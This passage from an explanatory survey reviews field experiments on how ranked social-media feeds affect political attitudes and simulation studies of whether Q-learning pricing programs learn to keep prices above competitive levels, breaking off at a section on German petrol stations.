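If one person switches to the chronological feed after a year, the angry share falls by 6 points, from 86% to 80%. If the platform had never ranked posts, the share would have been 50% instead of 86%. By then, most of the effect of ranking reaches people whichever feed they use.

These numbers are invented, and creators could also shift in the opposite direction. If readers grew tired of angry posts and clicked on them less, the retrained system would favour calm posts, and creators would have a reason to make more of them. Researchers have learned much more about readers than about creators from field experiments on feeds.

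### What ranked feeds show people

The programs in these simulations are tiny. The largest platforms' recommenders are now big models, so experiments on real feeds test the feedback loop in systems far larger than a simple learner. These recommenders are not general-purpose models, however, and the EU's Digital Services Act regulates such platforms by the size of their audience.

Twitter, now called X, began ranking posts by predicted relevance in 2016 but kept a randomly chosen control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to measure how much ranking increased the reach of posts by elected politicians in seven countries. In six of the seven, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

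Smaller studies of the same platform have less consistent results. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that, for 51 far-left participants, ranking amplified posts from far-left friends by about 22%, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, had each participant spend a week on the ranked feed and a week on the chronological one. The ranked feed showed less news, and that news may have been more moderate. These results do not necessarily contradict one another, because the studies covered different people and counted different things, and the company can change its ranking at any time.

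A feed can also affect how people feel as they read. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* surveyed Twitter users about their reactions to individual tweets. Compared with tweets from a chronological feed, tweets the platform selected to maximize engagement (such as clicks and replies) tended to make people feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. The study doesn't show whether these reactions last.

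### Experiments that found little change in attitudes

Around the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff together made the largest attempt to measure lasting effects, using Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the two parties did not change significantly.

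Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested concerns about echo chambers more directly. They first measured what all active adult US users saw. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

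The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users, ranking posts from like-minded sources lower in some users' feeds for three months. The like-minded share of those feeds fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. More of the replacement posts came from neutral sources than from the other side. Participants became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

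Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* describes a third experiment, which hid reshared posts from Facebook users. That did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which accompanies an interview with Guess. Earlier studies of YouTube's recommendations had found little evidence of filter bubbles, feeds that mostly repeat what a person already likes or believes.

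These results are evidence against the simple account that a ranked feed polarizes its readers and a different feed soon reverses the effect. They are weaker evidence about how people came to hold their views, because most participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiments began.

### Experiments that found an effect

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), 1,256 participants used X for ten days while a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Software then moved those posts up or down in X's ranked feed. The reranking changed affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other.

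Seeing fewer hostile posts lowered participants' ratings of their own anger by about 5 points and of their sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised both by similar amounts. These changes had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Participants opened X about equally often in every group, so the platform may be able to show less hostility without people using it much less, at least over ten days.

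Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both starting and stopping use of a ranked feed in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 active US users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment.

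Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made opinions on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Neither party identification nor affective polarization changed. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these measures. This second group was about three times as large as the first, so its size doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect.

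The likely explanation is the accounts that people followed. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations than the chronological one. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Anyone who followed such an account would keep seeing its posts even after turning the ranking off. The researchers reconstructed what the chronological feeds of people who had switched would contain, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

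In the experiment, a ranking system's output changed whom people followed, and a platform can feed that information back into how it ranks later posts. The experiment doesn't show whether more retraining would push opinions further in the same direction, have no further effect, or reverse the shift.

People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from those who never change the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for things like a taste for independence. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, on one platform during one summer. It is also no larger than the smallest effects the Facebook study could rule out. Affective polarization didn't change in either study, so their results are more compatible than the headlines suggest.

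### What experiments on individuals can miss

All of these experiments changed some people's feeds on a platform that otherwise stayed the same. Someone who switched to a chronological feed still read posts by creators who were competing for places in the ranked one, and their friends still passed on what the ranking had shown them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about Guess and colleagues' experiment, which was not designed to measure how ranking changes what people produce. In the example of angry and calm posts, such an experiment would detect only the 6 points, not the other 30.

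The results of short experiments can also depend heavily on when they are run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from a ranked feed to a chronological one in many different months. Engagement rose in about a third of them, so an experiment lasting a few weeks could give the opposite result from one run later in the year.

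Neither problem is evidence that ranking has large hidden effects. The argument about creators could be used to dismiss any experiment that found no effect, even on a platform where ranking has none, and it doesn't predict the direction of the missing effect. Experiments in which people left Facebook entirely are slightly more informative, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. In one from 2018, political polarization fell, but participants also lost their friends' messages and gained free time, so the result can't be credited to ranking alone.

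Researchers can instead study changes that a platform makes for everybody. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined three changes that moved Facebook's ranking towards personal posts and away from publishers and politics. It used data from before each change to predict what people would have seen without the change, then compared the prediction with what they saw over the next one to four years. In one comparison, the volume of political posts in people's feeds changed by less than 1%, and the difference was not statistically significant until the third year.

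A comparison like that includes creators' responses and lasts long enough for those responses to matter. But it has no control group, and over four years an election or a pandemic can change what people post far more than a ranking rule does. A platform could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing whole regions or language communities and changing the ranking for everyone in them, so that local creators faced the new ranking too.

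## Pricing algorithms that learned high prices without talking, 2016 to 2021

Experiments on feeds are hard to interpret partly because people make up so much of the system. But when rival sellers let learning programs set their prices, researchers can simulate the whole market, read everything the programs have learned, and change a price themselves. Calvano and colleagues did this in the simulations mentioned earlier, after a dispute over whether programs could learn to keep prices high without contact between their owners.

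### A cartel without an agreement

Two law professors, Ezrachi and Stucke, started much of the dispute with their 2016 book *Virtual Competition* and a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017). In most countries, competition law requires proof that rivals agreed to limit competition. Tacit collusion, in which each firm keeps its price high only because it expects rivals to match any cut, is legal. Ezrachi and Stucke argued that software would make tacit collusion easier. A program can spot a rival's price cut and match it almost at once, so the cut wins few customers and the rival has little reason to make it. A program can also raise its price and see within seconds whether rivals follow, before many customers leave.

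They described several ways software could be involved. People may fix prices themselves and use programs to carry out the deal, as US prosecutors said poster sellers on Amazon had done. Many sellers may rely on one company's algorithm, as Uber's drivers do, which is the shared vendor arrangement. Firms may separately design software that reacts to rivals in predictable ways, which is close to fixed rules. In the case they called the "Digital Eye", each firm tells a learning program only to maximize profit, and the programs learn to charge high prices on their own. These mutual learners are the hardest for the law to reach, because the firms made no agreement and may not have intended the result. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) still uses the term "Digital Eye".

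Economists Kai-Uwe Kühn, Steven Tadelis and Ulrich Schwalbe doubted that independent programs could learn to charge high prices without communicating. Klein (2018) summarizes their objection in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*. Rivals have to settle on one of many possible high prices, and on what each will do if another undercuts it. In the two-shop example, a shop that raises its price to €6 alone earns less, and its rival can't tell whether the target is €6 or €5. Experiments with people suggested that solving this problem usually requires illegal communication. In every known case of collusion that involved algorithms, people had also broken the law.

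Earlier simulations didn't settle the matter. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that firms run by Q-learning produced less than the competitive amount, which pushes prices up. But firms with no memory and no concern for the future cut output even more, and such firms cannot deter one another from cheating, so the high prices might have come from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined what their programs would do in every situation as well as the prices they charged.

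### Two sellers and fifteen prices

The main version of their experiment has two identical firms with slightly different products, each of which costs 1 to supply. Both firms set prices at the same moment in every period. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is:

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / ( e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 )

The 1 at the end of the formula represents customers who buy from neither firm. A firm's profit is its price minus 1, multiplied by its share of customers. With these numbers, the competitive benchmark price is about 1.47, at which each firm serves 47% of customers and earns 0.223 a period. At the joint monopoly price of about 1.93, each firm serves 36% of customers but earns 0.337, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

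The programs have none of this information. Each chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive benchmark to just above the monopoly price. It stores only the two firms' prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Its table has one entry for each price in each situation, or 3,375 in total. The discount factor is 0.95. Each entry starts at the value the price would have if the rival chose at random forever.

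In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the learning rate is 0.15 and the chance of a random price in period t is e^(−0.000004t). That chance starts at 100%, is still about 14% after 500,000 periods, and falls to about 2% after a million. Random exploration alone visits each entry about 20 times on average.

A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods otherwise. Nearly all sessions settled, taking from about 400,000 periods to several million depending on how much the programs explored. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, so a lucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain the results.

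### How high the profits went

To compare different markets, they used the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means the firms earn what they would at the competitive benchmark, and a gain of 1 means they earn what a monopolist would. Average gains ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations of settings. In the version described above, the average was 85%, so each firm earned about 0.223 + 0.85 × (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.320.

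The profit gain overstates how far prices rose towards the monopoly level, because profit changes little near its peak. Two firms earn 0.320 each when both charge about 1.77, which is only about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but still about 20% above the competitive price.

In 28% of sessions, both firms ended up charging the same constant price. In another 37%, each firm's price was constant but the two differed. In the rest, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually of two periods.

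### The forced price cut

High prices could mean that the programs had failed to find a profitable price cut, or that they had learned that a cut would be unprofitable. To find out which, the researchers waited until a pair of programs had settled into stable behavior, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both set prices as they had learned to.

In one common outcome, both firms charged about 1.78 and earned about 0.323 a period. If one firm is forced to cut its price to 1.58, then by the demand formula it earns about 0.354 in that period, a gain of roughly 0.03, while its rival's profit falls to about 0.22. In the next period, the rival cuts its price by 13% on average, to about 1.54. The first firm also lowers its price slightly further, to about 1.55, and earns only about 0.25. Its loss in this one period is already more than twice its earlier gain.

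Both prices then climb back, and the punishment usually ends after five to seven periods. The cut costs the firm that made it 3 to 4% of its discounted profit. Across all sessions, more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. The rival punishes the cut only because, given the previous period's prices, the highest entry in its table is for a low price.

The size of the cut made little difference to the rival's response. After a small cut, both programs went below the price the researchers had imposed, which a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not do. The program forced to cut also lowered its own price in the next period, when its rival's last price was still high, so its table already reflected the coming price war.

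### Why they called it collusion

Economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme makes keeping them more profitable than undercutting them. The forced price cuts are the most direct evidence of such a scheme. Calvano and colleagues found a second kind of evidence by removing what the scheme needs to work.

A program with no memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, and a program that ignores future profit doesn't take such a response into account when setting prices. If the high prices came from poor learning, they should persist when memory is removed or future profit is given less weight. Without memory, however, the profit gain nearly disappeared. When the researchers lowered the discount factor, which sets the weight on future profit, from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, close to the 12% that two firms would earn by rounding the competitive price up to the next available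 one. The gain rose slightly when they lowered the discount factor further, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

They also calculated the best possible response to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both programs were playing that best response at the prices that actually occurred. The average shortfall was 0.2% of discounted profit, so even a very clever rival would have gained little by exploiting these programs. In situations that seldom arose, the average shortfall was larger, at just under 2%.

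This is a good answer to the suspicion that the programs had learned nothing useful. It also answers the sceptics' point about coordination, but only for programs that practise with the same rival for a long time. When the researchers paired programs that had each settled with a different rival, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Each program had therefore mostly learned an arrangement with one particular rival, and a test against an unfamiliar one would at first show little sign of high prices.

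*Artificial Collusion* also objects that the programs take too long to learn. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. However, profits began to rise well before the programs settled, and firms could do some of the training in simulations.

### More firms, unequal costs and random demand

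Collusion usually gets harder as a market becomes more crowded or less predictable. Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of their market at a time and found that the profit gain shrank but never came close to zero:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms, steady demand | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| One firm's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
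| Demand varies a little at random | 80% |
| Demand varies more at random | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

The gain falls with more firms partly because the task is larger. Each firm needs a table of about 50,000 entries when there are three firms and more than 750,000 when there are four, but the programs explored no longer than before. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, the gain with three firms rose to nearly 75%. Punishments in these larger markets were generally harsher and longer.

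Unequal costs do not seem to have made it harder for the programs to coordinate. The less efficient firm got more than its proportional share of the extra profit. Favouring that firm kept the combined profit below its maximum, which would have required shifting sales to the firm with lower costs.

In the test with the most variable demand, a term in the demand formula that is normally 1 changed to 0.37 or 2.72 in two thirds of the periods, and the programs had to set prices before they could see its value. The random entry and exit of a firm was more disruptive. Fewer than 10% of those sessions ended with every program playing its best response, and many price cuts became profitable.

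The study never combined several of these difficulties, as real markets do. It also left out lasting changes in one firm's costs. A program that reads only prices can't distinguish a rival's price cut caused by lower costs from one meant to take its customers.

### Firms that take turns

Online sellers seldom change their prices at exactly the same moment. In a study published in its final form in 2021, Klein had two Q-learning firms set prices in turn, so that each could respond to the other's current price. Their products were identical and cost nothing to supply, and all customers bought the cheaper one. Each firm chose among seven prices from 0 to 1 based only on its rival's current price, so its table of learned values had 49 entries, one for each combination of the two firms' prices.

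At the monopoly price of 0.5, each firm in this market earns 0.125 a period. A firm that undercuts to 1/3 takes the whole market and earns 0.222 a period until its rival moves. Klein's competitive benchmark was a cycle in which the firms undercut each other step by step, then return to a high price and start again, earning an average of about 0.061 each a period.

After 500,000 periods, in 667 of 1,000 runs, profits were above that benchmark and neither firm could have done better by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of those runs, the firms earned the full monopoly profit. Klein then forced one firm to cut its price in each of these 241 runs. The rival's response started a downward price spiral that cost the first firm more than it had gained from the cut, and within a few periods the price was back at 0.5. Averaged across runs, the return looks gradual, as in the other experiment, but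 in each run the price jumped back in a single step.

With 25 possible prices instead of seven, hardly any runs ended with both firms playing a best response. Most settled into a repeating cycle of small price cuts followed by a sudden rise. Within a run, the same firm always made the costly first increase, and its rival benefited. Average profits were still above the benchmark. Most of these runs don't meet the stricter definition of collusion, but buyers still paid more than they would have under competition.

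### Programs compared with people

People also collude tacitly, so the harm from pricing programs depends partly on whom they replace. Klein noted that the programs in the turn-taking market did no better than people had in an earlier laboratory experiment. Werner (2025) compared the two more thoroughly in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, putting both in the same market in online experiments with 313 participants in 2021.

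Werner's market has 60 simulated customers, who each buy one unit from the cheapest seller for at most 4. Sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 and have no costs. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. People played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new opponents each time. The table gives the average market price, meaning the lowest price on offer:

| | Two firms | Three firms |
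|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Q-learning programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Two programs kept prices almost at the monopoly level and clearly outdid two people in every game. Three programs outdid three people in the first two games, but the people had caught up by the third, when there was no significant difference.

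The comparison somewhat favors the programs. People had 53 rounds in all, while the two-firm programs explored so slowly that after 100 million rounds of practice they would still have chosen at random 37% of the time. Werner also picked the settings that produced the best-performing program. Across the full range of settings, 53% of the programs in three-firm markets learned to charge the competitive price.

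Werner then had people compete with the best-performing program, which had stopped learning and followed a fixed rule. It charged 4 if all firms had charged 4, or all had charged 1, in the previous round. In nearly all other cases it charged 1. After any price cut, the program therefore charged the competitive price of 1 for a round, then went back to 4 if everyone else had also charged 1.

When one person played against one such program, the average price over the three games was 2.61, which was not significantly different from the 2.48 when two people played each other. In three-firm markets, replacing one person with a program lowered the average from 1.86 to 1.32, though the evidence for this difference is weak. The two remaining people usually failed to settle on a joint response to the program. With two programs and one person, the average was 2.48.

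The number of firms also changed whether exploiting the rule earned a person more than always charging 4. A person could charge 3 whenever the program was about to charge 4, and 1 in the round after. Against one program, this earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105 a round, compared with 120 for always charging 4. Against two programs, it earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100, compared with 80. Werner estimated that 29% of people had found this strategy by the last game in both kinds of market, even though it earned them less than always charging 4 when they faced one program.

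## Whether the learned high prices are collusion, 2021 to 2026

Calvano and colleagues called their Q-learning sellers collusive because each program responded to a forced price cut by cutting its own price, which made the first cut unprofitable. Most of their critics accept that prices in the simulations end up high, but dispute whether real firms would reach such prices and whether the risk of retaliation is what keeps prices high.

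### Slow learning and identical software

Calvano and colleagues' programs discount future profit by 5% a period, so profit 100 periods away counts for 0.6% of its face value. At that rate, collusion that takes hundreds of thousands of periods to learn is worth almost nothing, and *Artificial Collusion* bases its complaint about slow learning on this. A firm may care more about the future than its program's setting implies, but it would still have to pay for years of experiments first.

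*Artificial Collusion* also objects that the rivals are too similar, since they use the same learning rule with the same settings, choose from the same kind of price list and start at the same moment. A firm would have good reason to use a different rule, because the first alternative the researchers tried did better than Q-learning. The researchers suspect that rivals would need an explicit cartel agreement to end up with such similar software. In their view, competition agencies have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or design them to collude.

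Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, partly answers the complaint about speed. A Q-learning table changes one cell at a time, so the program learns nothing about a price of 1.74 from a sale at 1.70. Frick replaced the table with neural networks, which adjust their estimates for nearby prices together and experiment more where those estimates are poor. In the same simulated market, some pairs of programs learned to keep prices high within about 50,000 periods. That is about six months if prices change every five minutes, or six years if they change every hour.

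The faster programs colluded less, with an average profit gain of about 30%, compared with 85% in the best-known version of the original experiment. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than it sounds, because the figure was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to gain from a cut. However, the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. The competing programs in Frick's study also ran the same software from the same starting point, so the study doesn't answer the complaint about similarity.

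### Programs that meet a stranger

A firm could avoid most of the costly experiments by training its program in a simulation, but in the real market the program would face a rival it had not trained against. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this case in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They trained pairs of Q-learners in much the same market, with 20 possible prices, and got average profit gains of 70 to 87%, depending on the firms' costs. They then switched off learning and matched programs from separate training runs.

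When programs were paired with new rivals from other training runs, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there, even though the runs differed only in their random numbers. In some cases two programs had each learned the same high price with their old partners but could not reach it together, because their tables gave conflicting responses to any other pair of prices. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the profit gain was 72% lower on average than in training.

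Letting the programs continue to learn restored much of the gain, as it had when Calvano and colleagues paired theirs with new rivals, but Eschenbaum and colleagues thought this took too long to be practical. It worked better to design the programs to see only their own last price. These programs earned about as much against new rivals as against the ones they had trained with, and in markets with higher costs, those profits were well above the competitive level. The researchers concluded that agencies should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their software before it sets any prices.

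The high prices that survived best in this study came from programs that can't see their rival's price. Once learning stops, such a program can't punish a price cut, so those high prices didn't depend on a threat of punishment.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) tested pricing programs that had not played each other before and had limited time to adapt. They trained Q-learners and sorted them by how well they colluded with their partners and how easily a rival could exploit them. Each firm then chose a type of program and a learning rate, knowing that its rival was doing the same. The chosen programs played for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes.

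When both firms had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium both picked a type that colluded well but was easy to exploit, and let it adapt quickly. Neither could do better by changing its own choice, and the profit gain was about 70%. In another equilibrium, where firms chose at random among three options, the gain was about 50%. But when one firm's cost was 0.8, collusion didn't last, because that firm earned more by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found a gain of 76% with a much larger cost difference, but they gave both firms the same settings instead of letting each choose its own.

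These results weaken the objections about time and identical software, at least for firms with equal costs. The simulation still favored the firms, because training was free and each firm knew the other's costs. Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats among the trained pairs. A threat is credible if the program would benefit from carrying out the punishment.

### High prices without threats

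Prices may stay high without threats. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin studied learning programs that operated batteries and found that apparent collusion could come from too little exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza worked out how this can happen through what they call spontaneous coupling.

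One of their examples has two firms with no costs, which sell the same product at a price of either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy 3 units minus the lower price. The cheaper firm makes all the sales, or the two share them equally if their prices match. A firm's profit in each case is:

| | Rival charges 0.5 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Firm charges 2 | 0 | 1 |

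The low price earns more whatever the rival charges, so the competitive benchmark is 0.5. Suppose each firm uses a simple Q-learner that ignores future profit and stores no past prices. It keeps two estimates, one of what each price earns. After each round, it takes the estimate for the price it charged and moves it a tenth of the way towards the profit it received. It can't punish a rival, because it never receives the rival's price as an input.

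Now suppose both firms have just switched to the low price, and both programs estimate that it earns 0.85 and that the high price earns 0.80. The table shows what happens if neither experiments. The last column is for a different kind of program, which also updates its estimate for the price it did not charge:

| Rounds at the low price | Estimate for 0.5 | Estimate for 2 | Estimate for 2 if the program updates both |
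|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.583 |

After three rounds, each ordinary program's estimate for the high price is above its estimate for the low one, so both return to the high price at the same time. Each then earns 1 a round, and its estimate for the high price climbs towards 1. Neither estimate reflects the fact that the high price earns nothing against a rival that charges 0.5. Trying the high price during the low-price rounds would have shown this, but a program that picks a random price 10% of the time has an 86% chance of getting through three rounds without doing so.

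Experiments eventually end the high-price period too. A program that tries 0.5 while its rival charges 2 earns 1.25, which raises its estimate for the low price. After enough such experiments, it begins to undercut regularly. The rival then earns nothing at 2 and soon lowers its price as well, and the cycle starts again. Each program estimates the value of the high price mainly from periods when the other is also charging it, so it overestimates what that price earns.

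Much more exploration would break the cycle. Banchio and Mantegazza calculated how much in a game where two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool. The pool multiplies the money by g, a number between 1 and 2, and splits it equally. Keeping the $2 always pays more, but both players do better if both contribute. For programs that start with identical estimates, a cycle of mostly cooperative play is possible if the chance of a random action is below:

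1 − √((2 − g) / g)

If g is 1.8, the limit is about 67%. Researchers usually set exploration at 10% or less. Below the limit, the starting estimates determine whether the programs enter the cycle or settle on keeping their money. The proof treats learning as a smooth process, but simulated programs behaved similarly.

The cycle depends on a program learning about its usual action much faster than about the alternative. The last column of the table shows what happens without that difference. After every round at the low price, the program calculates that charging 2 would have earned nothing and lowers its estimate for that price, so it never goes back to 2. This calculation, like the one for regret, assumes the rival's price would have stayed the same.

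John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had already seen the effect that Banchio and Mantegazza set out to explain. In their simulations, two firms sold identical products that cost 2 to supply, and chose among 100 prices up to 10. Programs that updated their estimate only for the price they had charged kept prices above the competitive level, while programs that also updated their estimates for all the other prices reached competitive prices. The second method requires a firm to estimate what it would have sold at prices it didn't charge.

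Coupling shows that programs can learn high prices without threats, but it may not explain the original experiment. Coupling doesn't depend on memory, yet Calvano and colleagues' programs lost nearly all their extra profit without it. In 2023 the researchers defended their result on similar grounds, distinguishing genuine collusion, which depends on retaliation and on how much the programs value future profit, from spurious high prices caused by overly optimistic initial estimates.

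### An audit of the punishments

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested the retaliation directly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the original market for 2 million periods each, then switched off learning and examined the finished tables. The average price was about 1.78, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, that is 0.67.

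Matching programs from different pairs at random lowered the average to 0.13, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53. Programs that had reached the same price with their old partners did no better when matched with each other. This agrees with Eschenbaum and colleagues' results.

The researchers then repeated the forced price cut within the original pairs and got much the same result as Calvano and colleagues: the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which should have benefited its rival, the rival still lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had earlier found the same response.

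A punishment rule could react to any departure from the usual price, so this result alone doesn't rule one out, but it makes the recovery after a price cut weaker evidence of punishment. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so those pairs would recover from any disturbance, whether or not it threatened the rival's profit. *Artificial Collusion* had already warned that strategies without a reward-punishment scheme can produce the same pattern of price cuts and recoveries.

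Another problem is that a forced cut tests only one way to cheat. A punishment that deters a one-week price cut may not deter a permanent one. Suppose that, of the two shops from earlier, the rival normally charges €6, but if the other shop undercuts it, it charges €4 the next week and then returns to €6. If the other shop cuts its price from €6 to €4 for one week, it earns €40 that week, €24 the next, and €36 a week after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth €353 in total, less than the €360 it would earn by never cutting. But if it stays at €4, its weekly earnings alternate between €40 and €32, which is worth €362.

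Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one program's table fixed and calculated the most profitable way to play against it. Switching to that strategy raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing as profitably as possible, and both programs did so in only one pair. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the strategies that would profit from undercutting.

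This is hard to reconcile with the original study, which found an average shortfall from a best response of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered changes to one price at a time, not whole plans. If it did cover whole plans, the two results conflict, and differences in training don't seem to fully explain why. When the researchers trained five pairs until the pairs met the original test for stability, the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large.

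A competitor also could not easily collect the 17.5%, because the calculation requires a complete copy of the rival's table and assumes that the rival never learns from losing sales. The result is good evidence that the programs' punishments have exploitable gaps, but a firm that sees only market prices would have to find those gaps by experiment.

Q-learners can, at least in principle, maintain punishments without such gaps. According to the usual folk theorem in game theory, patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) proves a version for learning programs. If Q-learners learn slowly enough and start close enough to an equilibrium in which any player who changed strategy alone would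 be worse off, they will probably keep playing it.

The theorem covers competitive outcomes as well as collusive ones, and it doesn't show that programs can find a collusive equilibrium from scratch. The audited programs mostly hadn't found one, since in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy.

### Higher prices and the definition of collusion

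At the average price in the audit, buyers pay about 20% more than the competitive price. By the market's demand formula, about 17% of customers buy from neither firm, up from 6%. These figures are the same whether the programs are colluding by punishing price cuts or have never learned how to profit from them.

High prices can arise faster without punishment. Frick tried another kind of neural-network learner, which reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months at one price change an hour. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Economists would not call that collusion, because a rival could profit by undercutting it, but the profit gain was far larger than the 30% from Frick's main programs.

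Buyers can also lose out before programs reach the competitive price. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models programs that gradually shift towards whichever of two prices is more profitable. These programs always end up at the low price, but their owners choose how fast they learn. In one example, two firms earn 8 each at the high price and lose 1 each at the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. When both start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and one learns at a speed of 1, the other does best by learning slightly slower, at about 0.91.

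Learning faster would lower that firm's price sooner, but it would also make the rival's price fall faster. Slower learning can be more profitable in this example because matching a low-price rival gains 2, while undercutting a high-price rival gains only 1. In markets where undercutting a high-price rival gains at least as much as matching a low-price one, firms always prefer to learn faster. A regulator who checked only the programs' final prices would miss the higher prices they charged before reaching them.

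The size of the harm also depends on details that have little to do with punishment, such as the number of possible prices. With training held at 2 million periods, the audit's price measure fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200, so buyers might lose much less when sellers have many prices to choose from. Prices were still above the competitive level, and longer training might have raised them.

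Most of the original Q-learning pairs make a one-period price cut less profitable than keeping prices high, but the audit suggests that few make the best available alternative plan less profitable too. What would bring prices down depends on why they are high. If the arrangement exists only between two particular programs, replacing one of them should disrupt it, at least until the new pair learns its own. If prices are high because of coupling, changing how the programs update their estimates could prevent high prices from returning.

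## Prices in real markets that adopted algorithms, 2016 to 2026

In real markets, unlike in simulations, researchers usually see only the prices and often have to guess which sellers use a pricing program. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, nevertheless calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises real prices "now substantial". That evidence comes mostly from petrol stations, online shops and US apartments. Mutual learning is a plausible explanation for the higher prices only at the German petrol stations, and even there the programs may have come from one vendor.

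### German petrol stations

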